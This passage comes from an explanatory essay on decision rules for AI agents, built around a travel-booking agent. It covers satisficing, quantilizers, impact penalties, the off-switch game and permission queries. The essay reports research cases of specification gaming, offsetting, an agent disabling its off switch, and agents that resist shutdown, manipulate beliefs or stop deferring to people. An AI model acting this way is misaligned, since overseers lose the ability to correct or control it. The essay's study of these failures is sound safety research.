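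The fares show the same thing. An agent that follows ordinary maximin and assumes that an hour is worth at most $90 books B, as an agent with the $800 limit does. If it assumes at most $160, it books C, as an agent with the $1,200 limit does. Schwartz and colleagues call maximin "a kind of cousin" of their rule, and reply that people often can't say what the worst possible outcome is. This has some practical force, because a traveller may find it easier to name a limit than the highest value their time could have. But the choice is then as sensitive to the limit as maximin's choice is to the assumed range.

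Sniedovich's other objection is more serious for an agent with a poor initial guess. Info-gap robustness measures how far the true value can be from the guess before an option first fails to meet the requirement, and does not count how the option performs beyond that point. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) includes an example in which the option that meets the requirement over most of the possible values ranks as less robust.

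Suppose the agent is also booking dinner and guesses that the traveller wants to eat at 7:00. One restaurant seats people from noon to midnight, except between 7:30 and 8:00. The other seats them only from 6:15 to 7:45. The guess can be off by 30 minutes at the first restaurant and 45 at the second, so the agent books the second, even though the first is open at almost any time the traveller might prefer. This can't happen with the fares, because a fare that exceeds the limit at one value of *v* also exceeds it at every higher value.

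If the guess is good, ignoring distant possibilities is reasonable. Schwartz and colleagues note that under certain conditions the more robust option is also the one more likely to be satisfactory. But supporters of info-gap theory recommend it for severe uncertainty, and Sniedovich considers it unsuitable there because the guess may be far from the truth. An agent that has watched someone order dinner fifty times can use the method more safely than one that has just met them.

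### Counting instead of measuring from a guess

The agent could avoid this problem by asking how many of the plausible possibilities an option works well in, wherever they lie. Analysts at the RAND Corporation do something like this in *Robust Decision Making*. In one study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, the analysts searched a large range of assumptions about the economy and the climate, picked out 1,611 plausible futures and looked for policies that did reasonably well across them.

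To judge that an option is satisfactory in "most" cases, the agent must decide how much weight to give each group of cases, and these weights look very much like probabilities. If the agent had trustworthy probabilities, it could just maximize expected utility.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to the objection when an analyst has a set of probability estimates, none of which is the correct one. They suggest that weighing these estimates isn't the same as saying how likely each is to be true. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and they find the objection harder to answer when the set contains possible states of the world, exactly one of which is real.

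They leave uncertainty about values aside, but the distinction matters for preferences too. If the traveller has a definite value of time that the agent doesn't know, only one value is correct and the objection applies in full. If the traveller has incomplete preferences, no single utility function is correct, so the agent can weigh the functions without estimating which one is, though it still has to justify the weights.

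Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why an agent should count how often an option is good enough rather than how often it is best. They compare each plausible view to a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and each gets 30%, the tax wins. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one combined policy would also vote for the other. An agent that counts only how often each option is best can make the same vote-splitting mistake when an airline lists two nearly identical fares.

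### How badly does an option miss?

Later work in operations research keeps the target but changes the measure. In the approach that Long, Sim and Zhou call *Robust Satisficing*, the user gives an acceptable cost instead of a range of possible errors, as *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) explains. The method then allows an option to miss the target when the assumptions are wrong, but limits how fast the miss can grow with the error. For the fares, the *fragility* of an option is the smallest *k* ≥ 0 such that

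$$\text{total cost}(v)\le T+k\,|v-40|\quad\text{for every possible }v.$$

Suppose an hour could be worth anything up to $100 and the limit is $800. Fare B has a fragility of 1, meaning it exceeds the limit by at most one dollar for each dollar of error in *v*. C's fragility is about 1.7 and A's is 5, so the agent books B. With a limit of $1,200, no fare can exceed the limit, so all three have zero fragility and the agent can choose B on its best guess. It no longer has to book C to guard against values of *v* that can't occur.

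*From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies this idea to a seller who doesn't know how much buyers value a product. It claims an advantage over older methods because it doesn't rely on a carefully calibrated set of possible distributions. In the flight example, though, the range of possible values still matters. If an hour could be worth up to $200, C has a fragility of 3.75 and B about 4.1, so the agent books C even with the $800 limit.

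### A good enough result can still come from a harmful plan

All these methods protect the traveller from errors in quantities in the agent's model. Suppose the agent finds a $120 "hidden-city" ticket that takes 5 hours. The ticket is for a flight to a more distant city, and the traveller gets off at the layover. Airlines forbid this and may cancel the return flight. If the agent counts only price and time, the ticket tolerates an error of $96 with the $800 limit, almost twice as much as B. A robust satisficer therefore books it. So does a maximizer, because the ticket has the lowest total at every value of *v*.

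Simon's satisficer might avoid it, but only by finding another adequate fare first. The target sets a minimum standard for price and time but doesn't limit harms the agent has left out. A satisficer also has no reason to reject an extreme method that meets the target. It might even build or hire a maximizer to do the job, since maximizing is often a very effective way to get a good enough result.

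### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that limits how often an agent does anything unusual. An agent that follows it, called a *quantilizer*, starts with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that someone trusted, such as a human travel agent, would take each action. It ranks the actions by its own utility function, keeps a top fraction, such as 10%, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

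Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under a quantilizer that keeps the top share *q*. Keeping only that share makes each surviving action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. If each action does some hidden harm *h*(*a*), which is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\sum_a Q(a)h(a)\le\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}h(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h].$$

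A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of actions in a base distribution does at most ten times as much expected harm as picking from the whole distribution. This limit holds even if the agent doesn't know what the harm is.

Suppose one in a thousand bookings by human agents is a hidden-city ticket, that each such ticket does the traveller $2,000 of hidden harm, and that the other bookings do none. The average harm is $2 per booking. A maximizer that overlooks the harm books the hidden-city ticket every time, doing $2,000 of harm per booking. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of bookings chooses that ticket 1% of the time, for an expected harm of $20. Keeping only the top 1% raises the expected harm to $200, and keeping only the top 0.1% makes the quantilizer no safer than the maximizer.

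Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out Taylor's proof that no other rule does better in this situation. If a rule makes some action *m* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, all the harm might lie in that action, so the rule can't guarantee less than *m* times the original harm. To guarantee no more than ten times the original harm, the agent can't make any action more than ten times as likely. Within that limit, it scores highest by putting as much probability as it can on the top-ranked actions, which is what a quantilizer does. An agent that takes an action with zero probability in the base distribution has no guarantee.

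The bound is weaker if the agent can also overlook benefits. Suppose human bookings have hidden benefits worth up to $50, such as a seat the traveller likes. An average hidden loss of $2 might then include much larger harms that the benefits partly offset. By selecting for price and time, the quantilizer could lose the benefits and keep the harms. Carey's extension of Taylor's theorem gives a bound of $470 for the top 10%, instead of $20.

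Carey shows that if no hidden harm can exceed $50 but hidden benefits can be any size, either maximizing or imitating the base distribution has a better guarantee than quantilizing. Maximizing falls at most $50 short of the agent's own estimate. An agent whose powers already limit the damage it can do may therefore gain nothing from aiming for less than the best. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

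Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading goals. In one, the goal rewarded a car for being far to the right, so a maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. The quantilizers learned from human play and did better on the true goal than the maximizers in all three tasks. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the car and pinball tasks, and clearly beat it only in the hopping task, when they kept the top 1%. The theorem applied only to the pinball task. The trained networks only approximated the ideal quantilizer, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they give limited support for using quantilizers in practice.

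Quantilizing can also become less safe when the agent makes a sequence of choices. If it keeps the top 10% of options at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. The agent can limit the increase to a factor of ten by quantilizing over complete plans instead, but the number of plans soon becomes too large to search.

The method also depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. If human agents book overpriced hotels for the commission in a third of cases, a limit of ten times that rate gives the traveller no useful protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis of why many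 kinds of decision-maker tend to seek power, so randomizing among high-scoring plans isn't enough to rule out that tendency.

Aiming for a good enough result also makes an agent perform worse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an agent optimize less would restrict its planning too much for the added safety to be worthwhile. This objection is stronger for an agent doing original research than for one booking a flight, where the difference between an excellent fare and a fairly good one may be $30.

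### Agents with aspirations instead of scores

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators want to remove the score altogether. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* argues that it may be impossible to write down a utility function that is safe to maximize. Heitzig's group instead gives the agent an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable results. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent gets no credit for an eleventh piece or a lower price.

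Their algorithm works out which expected totals the agent can still reach after each possible action. It then picks an action, choosing at random among several if necessary, so that the expected total stays within the aspiration. The agent updates its aim as the task unfolds. If it should spend $500 on a flight and a hotel, and the flight costs $260, it then aims to spend $240 on the hotel. If hotel prices are still uncertain, it may plan to spend more when they are high and less when they are low, as long as the average is $240. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will fulfil any feasible aspiration, provided its model of the task is correct and the task can never return to an earlier state.

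The guarantee covers averages, which may not be what the traveller wants. An agent that aims to spend exactly $300 on a fare can book B with probability 5/7 and C with probability 2/7. The average fare is then $300, but the traveller pays either $260 or $400. If they have only $300, they can't afford C. The user can avoid this by stating the aspiration as a probability, for example that the chance of spending more than $300 must be at most 1%.

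An aspiration usually leaves the agent with many adequate plans, including harmful ones. Dima and colleagues suggest that choosing among them at random already gives some protection, since a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. This works only if harmful plans are rare among the adequate ones. They therefore add general safety criteria that don't refer to particular human values. For instance, the agent can avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether deliberately or because of a fault. They recommend only making the agent more likely to choose actions that do well on these criteria, because fully optimizing any one of them could again produce unintended results.

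A softer choice rule doesn't make every goal safe. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an agent that "softly" maximizes a measure of how much power people have. Its analysis suggests that the agent would have many desirable incentives, but might also manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let them pause it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops the same approach, lists the same problems. Increasing human power is an open-ended aim, so the agent always has more to gain by continuing to run. With a limited task, such as buying ten pieces of fruit, the agent has no such reason to continue once it finishes.

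Even in a bounded task, the general criteria can miss an ordinary harm. The hidden-city ticket hardly makes the future more unpredictable, so an agent that checks only for unpredictability may still book it. Another of Dima and colleagues' criteria, which measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, is more likely to catch the harm. The agent might learn this default by watching people do similar tasks. If human agents almost never book such tickets, neither will an agent that stays close to what they do. But this protection relies on the human agents' knowledge of what travellers mind, and it depends on how good the default policy is.

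## What should an agent do by default when it has not been told?

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday. While making the change, the agent notices that the airline has brought forward the traveller's flight home, and that passengers can switch flights for free until midnight. The traveller hasn't mentioned the flight, so the agent has to use a default. Each of the four obvious defaults suits some travellers better than others.

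| Default | What the agent does | When it suits the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leaves the flight alone | They would accept whatever happens without the agent's help |
| Keep the world as it would otherwise be | Changes the hotel and repairs anything the change disturbs | They were content with how things were going before the agent stepped in |
| Keep options open | Switches to a flight they can still cancel | They will know later what they want, and waiting costs little |
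| Ask | Sends a message before midnight | They will answer in time and know better than the agent |

Doing nothing doesn't always keep things as they would otherwise be. If the new hotel dates cancel an airport pickup, an agent that does nothing more leaves the traveller without a ride.

From about 2017, AI safety researchers tried to build defaults like these into an agent's reward by subtracting a penalty for changing the world too much.

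### Compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give these *impact penalties* a general form. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s′* is the *baseline* (the state the agent compares with the actual one), *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot walks around a vase because knocking it over would save only a few seconds. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette because the omelette earns a large reward. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however much the person wanted it.

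The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a robot in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so with this baseline, two of the three penalties they tried led the robot to take the dish away.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes a different problem when the task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt, and the robot earned a reward for removing it. Under several of the penalties, the robot took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt, a behavior researchers call *offsetting*. It did this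 because the vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counted as a change from the baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removed this incentive with a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

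They also point out that each baseline depends on a different assumption about unknown preferences. Using the starting state makes sense if people have already arranged the world well for their purposes. The inaction baseline relies on processes already under way, such as the belt bringing the customer lunch. The stepwise version relies on those processes, including other people, to keep adapting to what the agent does.

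### Keeping states within reach

The agent also needs a measure of change. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it is already there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set *S* of all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr).$$

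Suppose a box blocks an agent's way, and the agent could reach all ten possible states if it did nothing. The short route earns 1 but requires pushing the box into a corner, which puts six states permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.6. The longer route earns 0.9 and requires pushing the box to the right, which puts one state permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.1. With β = 1, the short route totals 0.4 and the longer route 0.8, so the agent takes the longer route. A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. If neither push allows that, the penalty is 1 for both routes, so the agent takes the short route and traps the box.

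The simpler penalty failed Krakovna and colleagues' version of the box test with every baseline. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in the box, vase and sushi tests. These tests used simulated worlds of a few squares, and the exact calculation is impractical in much larger ones.

Relative reachability also gives every state equal weight. Losing access to the only state in which a family photograph is intact counts no more than losing access to one in which a chair stands by the window. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, but this again requires the agent to know what people care about.

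### Keeping goals within reach

Turner and colleagues measure change by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect on goal *i* if it took action *a* now, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

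The numerator is the total change in the agent's ability to pursue the extra goals, and the denominator puts it on a standard scale. This version requires the extra goals to have positive rewards. The formula includes these goals, which the agent doesn't pursue, because an action that makes many goals harder or easier probably does the same to the goal the agent's designers really wanted. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine can no longer make anything that requires that machine, even after its designers correct its instructions.

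Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in one test. The full method passed all five tests when it planned with a perfect model of its surroundings. It didn't trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or stop a pallet from reaching someone. A version that learned without such a model disabled its off switch.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because of the off-switch test. An agent that prevents its own shutdown can achieve more than one that allows it, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage the agent from preventing shutdown. The original form of relative reachability failed this test. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also hinder changes people want.

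*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in a much larger simulated world, with billions of states, and compared it with an ordinary learning agent on four tasks. Using a single extra goal, the method reduced side effects to 28% of the ordinary agent's level on one task, 39% and 63% on two others, and about 75% on the fourth. It earned more reward than the ordinary agent on two tasks, about the same on one and less on another. With a much heavier penalty, the agent stopped moving.

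The method can still miss harms that leave the agent's abilities unchanged. A robot that reads its owner's diary can do almost everything afterwards that it could before, so the penalty is close to zero.

### Later criticism

The stepwise baseline also has a defect, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* with a robot that has to leave the house to go shopping. If the robot leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would break the vase, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, because the vase would be intact if the robot had stayed at home.

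Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the inaction baseline. Their new method rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, but only those it could have done if it had remained inactive. An exact version avoided both side effects and interference in the four tests where they could compute it. In the hardest test they had to use an approximation, and the agent averaged about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

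One proposed way to prevent offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own actions, is to reward every state in which the task is complete. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) objected that an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown, and they concluded that offsetting was still unsolved. A robot that opens a door to do its task should close it afterwards, because opening it was only a means to the task, but a robot that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt shouldn't put it back, because saving it was the purpose. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to know why the person wanted the task done.

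Lindner and colleagues also imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the system either shuts the plant down or still chooses the poisonous process. Where tiny movements have large and unpredictable consequences, every action differs greatly from inaction, so a penalty strong enough to prevent harm may prevent all action.

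*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that attainable utility preservation offered no principled way to set the weight of the penalty and no guarantee about how often the agent does harm. Their method raises the weight after each observed harm and lowers it after safe actions, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. This suits an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, but it doesn't protect someone from a single loss they can't recover from.

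### What people have already arranged

An impact penalty protects a vase and a crumpled receipt equally if losing either would remove the same number of future options. But the state of a room is evidence of what its owner wants. If a vase has stood unbroken in a busy hallway for years, people have probably been walking around it to avoid breaking it.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, turns this idea into a method. The agent assumes that a person has been acting on their preferences for some time, and infers which preferences would have led to the state it finds. Because the agent assumes the person was steering towards this state, the inferred preferences usually rate it as the best possible one, and an agent that followed them alone would do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add them to the stated goal:

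$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{person}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{stated}},$$

where each θ is a list of weights on features of the world, and λ determines how much the stated goal counts. They tested the method in simulated environments where the stated goal left out something the person cared about.

A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), applied the idea to more complex simulations, including a running cheetah. The system starts from a few observed states and simulates backwards in time to work out what must have happened. It performed fairly well on the original tasks, but the paper acknowledges that such evidence can't completely replace other information about the goal.

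Krakovna and colleagues expected the 2019 method to make an agent interfere when its surroundings change, because the method treats the starting state as something to preserve. The way people have arranged things also reflects what they could afford and had time for, as well as their preferences. For example, a traveller whose last thirty flights were all in economy may hate economy but have an employer who won't pay for anything else.

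### What a stated goal is evidence for

Instructions also carry more information about some situations than others. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the agent treats a stated reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues describe the agent as considering all the reward functions that agree with the stated one in its training situations, then choosing cautiously when it meets a new situation.

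Suppose a travel manager writes "book the cheapest fare with at most one stop" while thinking about flights within Europe. The rule works well for those flights, but then the agent has to book a trip to Asia, and the cheapest fare has a stop in a country where the traveller would need a visa. Visas never came up on the European trips, so the manager could have written the same rule whether or not they cared about visas. An agent that takes the rule literally books the fare, while one that uses inverse reward design treats the rule as poor evidence about visas and picks another flight.

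The same caution can make the agent miss something good. If the cheapest fare instead includes a free hotel night, which the manager also never considered, a cautious agent may avoid that too. The method also assumes that the stated goal was right for the original situations. If the manager forgot about luggage on the European flights, the agent will keep booking fares without it.

### When to hand over the decision

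The agent can also ask the person instead of inferring the answer from such evidence. The *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others devised at Berkeley, shows when it has a reason to ask. In Quanta Magazine's version, a robot named Robbie must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet, who either lets it make the booking or stops it.

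Let *u* be the value of the booking to Harriet. If she always knows her own mind, asking gives her the better of *u* and 0, whatever *u* is. Robbie has to choose once for all the possibilities, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]\ge\max(\mathbb{E}[u],0).$$

If every value from −40 to +60 is equally likely, booking the room without asking is worth 10 on average. If Robbie asks, Harriet accepts 60% of the time, when the room is worth 30 on average, and otherwise gets 0, so asking is worth 18 on average. Robbie should therefore ask unless the burden of interrupting her outweighs the gain of 8.

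Asking is worth less if Harriet makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whatever the stakes.

| What Robbie believes the room is worth | Book it | Do nothing | Ask, no mistakes | Ask, 20% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to +60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 12.8 |
| Anything from −10 to +30 | 10 | 0 | 11.25 | 8.75 |
| Exactly +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

With the widest range, asking is better than booking as long as Harriet makes mistakes less than about 31% of the time. With the narrower range, the limit is 10%. If Robbie is certain, any chance that Harriet makes a mistake makes booking better. This is why a robot that is too sure of itself has no reason to accept human control. Robbie books the room even if it is wrongly certain that Harriet will love it.

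Benavoli and colleagues, whose 2025 paper on incomplete preferences came up earlier, prove a version of this result for a robot that learns from a person's past choices. In their model, people make most of their mistakes when two options are close in value, so the mistakes tend to be less serious than Harriet's. If asking has any drawback, however small, a robot that is certain never asks, even if the person is perfectly rational. In 1,000 simulated decisions, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. An agent therefore needs to track how unsure it is, even if its best guesses are good.

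Incomplete preferences make the problem worse. When someone has to choose between options they can't compare, their changing answers look like mistakes, which gives a robot that is certain of its estimate a reason to stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the person can answer that the options are incomparable. Then, if the person is rational, neither acting nor doing nothing is clearly better for the robot than deferring to them.

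In their model, a person keeps the status quo unless they find the robot's proposal better, much as under Bewley's inertia rule. Even an agent that always asks therefore needs a safe default for when the person has no answer.

### When doing nothing does harm

In the hotel example, doing nothing was worth 0, which was better than a bad booking, but a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. The inaction baseline doesn't help if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving. Stepwise inaction can even leave other damage unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it.

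Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that a baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe course of action. The first view is reasonable for a cleaning robot that passes a leaking pipe, at least if the robot only has to avoid causing damage. It is much less reasonable for a car, because the passenger is relying on the agent to steer.

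Kosoy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another possible reference point, which is to compare the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. For driving, this is a better standard than inaction if a human is awake and ready to take over.

Stopping is often safer than doing nothing, but it can also cause trouble. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that she had often got stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. The cars avoided collisions, as their programmers intended, but held up everyone behind them.

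Benavoli and colleagues argue that a robot should put obeying a shutdown order above every other goal. A fixed bonus for obeying isn't enough. If obeying is worth 100 points and each unfinished task is worth 30, four tasks outweigh the order. They add that somebody has to prepare for what happens after the shutdown. A crew can safely switch off an aircraft's autopilot because a qualified pilot is there to take over. If no one can take over, the system needs a safe state to fall back on.

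Asking can also be dangerous if the answer comes late. Suppose Harriet's flight will land at midnight during a storm, and the last hotel room in the city is about to be taken. Sleeping at the airport would be worth −50 to her, and the room is worth between −40 and +60, so booking it is always better. If Robbie asks first, and there is a 50% chance that someone else takes the room before she sees the message, the average result is −20, compared with +10 if he books without asking.

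Now suppose the room is so expensive that paying for it might leave Harriet unable to cover her rent, and it could be worth as little as −200. Booking could turn out 150 points worse than not booking, and not booking could turn out 110 points worse than booking. If Robbie can tolerate a regret of only 50, neither choice is safe, and waiting for an answer may have the same result as not booking. If the hotel will hold the room until she lands, for a fee worth 10 points, Robbie can postpone the choice and lose at most the fee.

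Without such an offer, no default is safe, because each could leave Harriet worse off by more than Robbie's tolerance allows. Robbie could have avoided the problem by asking her, before she boarded, what to do if the flight was late.

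## Which permissions should it ask for before it starts?

An agent that asks for permission before it starts can wait for an answer without losing a hotel room or leaving a job half done. But a household robot affects hundreds of things as it moves around, and answering questions about every door, rug and cushion could take a person as much effort as doing the job themselves. The robot therefore has to work out which permissions matter for its task, which to ask for first and when it has asked enough.

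Permissions are stricter than impact penalties. If the owner says the carpet must stay clean, no saving of time makes up for dirtying it.

### The robot and the switch

The robot in the 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues must turn off a switch. It can take the quick route across the carpet or one of three routes through a room with boxes and out by a closed door. There it can push the first box aside, push the second box aside or walk around the boxes. The building also has a third box and another closed door.

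At first, only the robot's own position and the switch are free features, because the robot can't carry out the order without changing them. The carpet, the boxes and the doors are unknown and so count as locked. The robot therefore can't reach the switch, since even the slowest route requires opening a door. Standing still would change nothing, but it wouldn't complete the task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) therefore defines a safe plan as one that changes only free features and reaches the goal.

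The robot can look for such a plan with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear limits. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the number of times the robot expects to take action *a* in state *s*, with later times counting for less, and let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward. The robot solves

$$\max_x\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x(s,a)=0\ \text{for }s\in S_{\text{off}},\qquad\sum_{s\in G,\,a}x(s,a)\ge\delta_G.$$

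Here $S_{\text{off}}$ contains every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, *G* contains the goal states, and $\delta_G$ is how much time the robot must spend in them. Further equations keep *x* consistent with how the world works. If the program has a solution, the robot has a safe plan. If it has no solution even when the robot treats every unknown feature as free, no safe plan exists. Otherwise the robot has to ask for permission to change unknown features.

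### What it never needs to ask

An unknown feature is *relevant* if the best permitted plan would change it under some possible set of answers from the owner. The third box and the extra door are irrelevant because the best plan never changes them, whatever the owner says about the other features.

The robot only needs to ask about relevant features. If the owner's real wishes allow any way of reaching the switch, the best allowed way, by definition, changes only free and relevant features, so the robot can find it from those answers. If the answers rule out every plan that could be best, no plan is allowed.

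To find the relevant features, the robot assumes different answers from the owner and plans a route for each. If the owner allows everything, the best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. If the carpet is locked, the best route moves the first box and opens the door, so the first box and the door are relevant too. If the carpet and the first box are locked, the robot moves the second box instead, and if the second box is also locked, it goes around both boxes. If the carpet and the door are locked, there is no route. These five calculations cover all 16 combinations of answers about the carpet, the door and the two boxes, because every other combination gives one of the same results. In the worst case, though, the number of calculations doubles with each extra relevant feature.

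### Two ways to finish

In the 2020 version of the story, there is no way around the boxes, which leaves three routes. One requires permission for the carpet, another for the first box and the door, and the last for the second box and the door.

The robot can stop asking once it knows that everything on some route is free. It can also stop once it knows that every route includes something locked, and then it should tell the owner that it can't do the job safely. For example, if the owner says no to both the carpet and the door, every route is blocked, and the robot doesn't have to ask about the boxes.

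Zhang and colleagues show that both endings are *covering problems*, in which the aim is to hit every set on a list. To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot needs locked features that hit every route:

$$\{\text{carpet}\},\quad\{\text{box 1, door}\},\quad\{\text{box 2, door}\}.$$

To prove that a safe plan does exist, it needs free features that hit every *blocking set*. This is a group of features that would close every route if they were all locked, and that has no member to spare. Here there are two:

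$$\{\text{carpet, door}\},\quad\{\text{carpet, box 1, box 2}\}.$$

Permission for the door and the first box covers at least one feature in each of the two blocking sets, and it also opens a route. Any permissions that cover at least one feature in every blocking set will open a route. If they didn't, every route would contain a feature that the robot doesn't know to be free, and those features together would include a blocking set with no permitted feature in it.

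The robot has less control than the solver of an ordinary covering problem, because it chooses only what to ask about, and the owner's answer determines which of the two lists the question helps cover. The permission hits the blocking sets that contain it if the owner says yes, and the routes that need it if the owner says no.

The paper also gives a shortcut for listing the blocking sets, which looks for sets that share exactly one feature with each route, but it can miss some. Suppose one route needs features 1 and 2, a second needs 2 and 3, and a third needs 3 and 4. Locking features 2 and 3 closes all three routes, but the shortcut misses this set because it shares two features with the second route. A robot that received permission for features 1 and 4 would then stop asking, although it still had no route it could use. The original definition of a blocking set avoids this mistake.

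### Which question comes first?

Suppose the owner has already ruled out the carpet, so the robot needs permission for the door and either one of the boxes. Zhang and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the owner allows feature 1 (the door) with probability 0.5 and features 2 and 3 (the boxes) with probability 0.6 each, all independently.

If the robot asks about the door first, there is a 50% chance of a no, which ends the questioning. After a yes, it asks about a box. There is a 60% chance that this gives it a route after two questions, and otherwise it must ask about the other box. The average number of questions is

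$$0.5\times1+0.5\times(0.6\times2+0.4\times3)=1.7.$$

It may seem more natural to choose the route most likely to be allowed and start with the permission the owner is most likely to give. The two routes are equally likely here, so the robot picks one and asks about its box. After a yes, it asks about the door and finishes with two questions. After a no, it turns to the other route and asks about that box. Another no ends the matter at two questions, while a yes means a third question, about the door. The average is

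$$0.6\times2+0.4\times(0.4\times2+0.6\times3)=2.24.$$

The second approach wastes questions because permission to move a box is useless if the door has to stay shut. It also means looking for an allowed route when there is only a 42% chance that either route is allowed.

Zhang and colleagues' simpler rule gives each question a score for its expected progress on both lists. If the owner allows a feature with probability *p*, its score is

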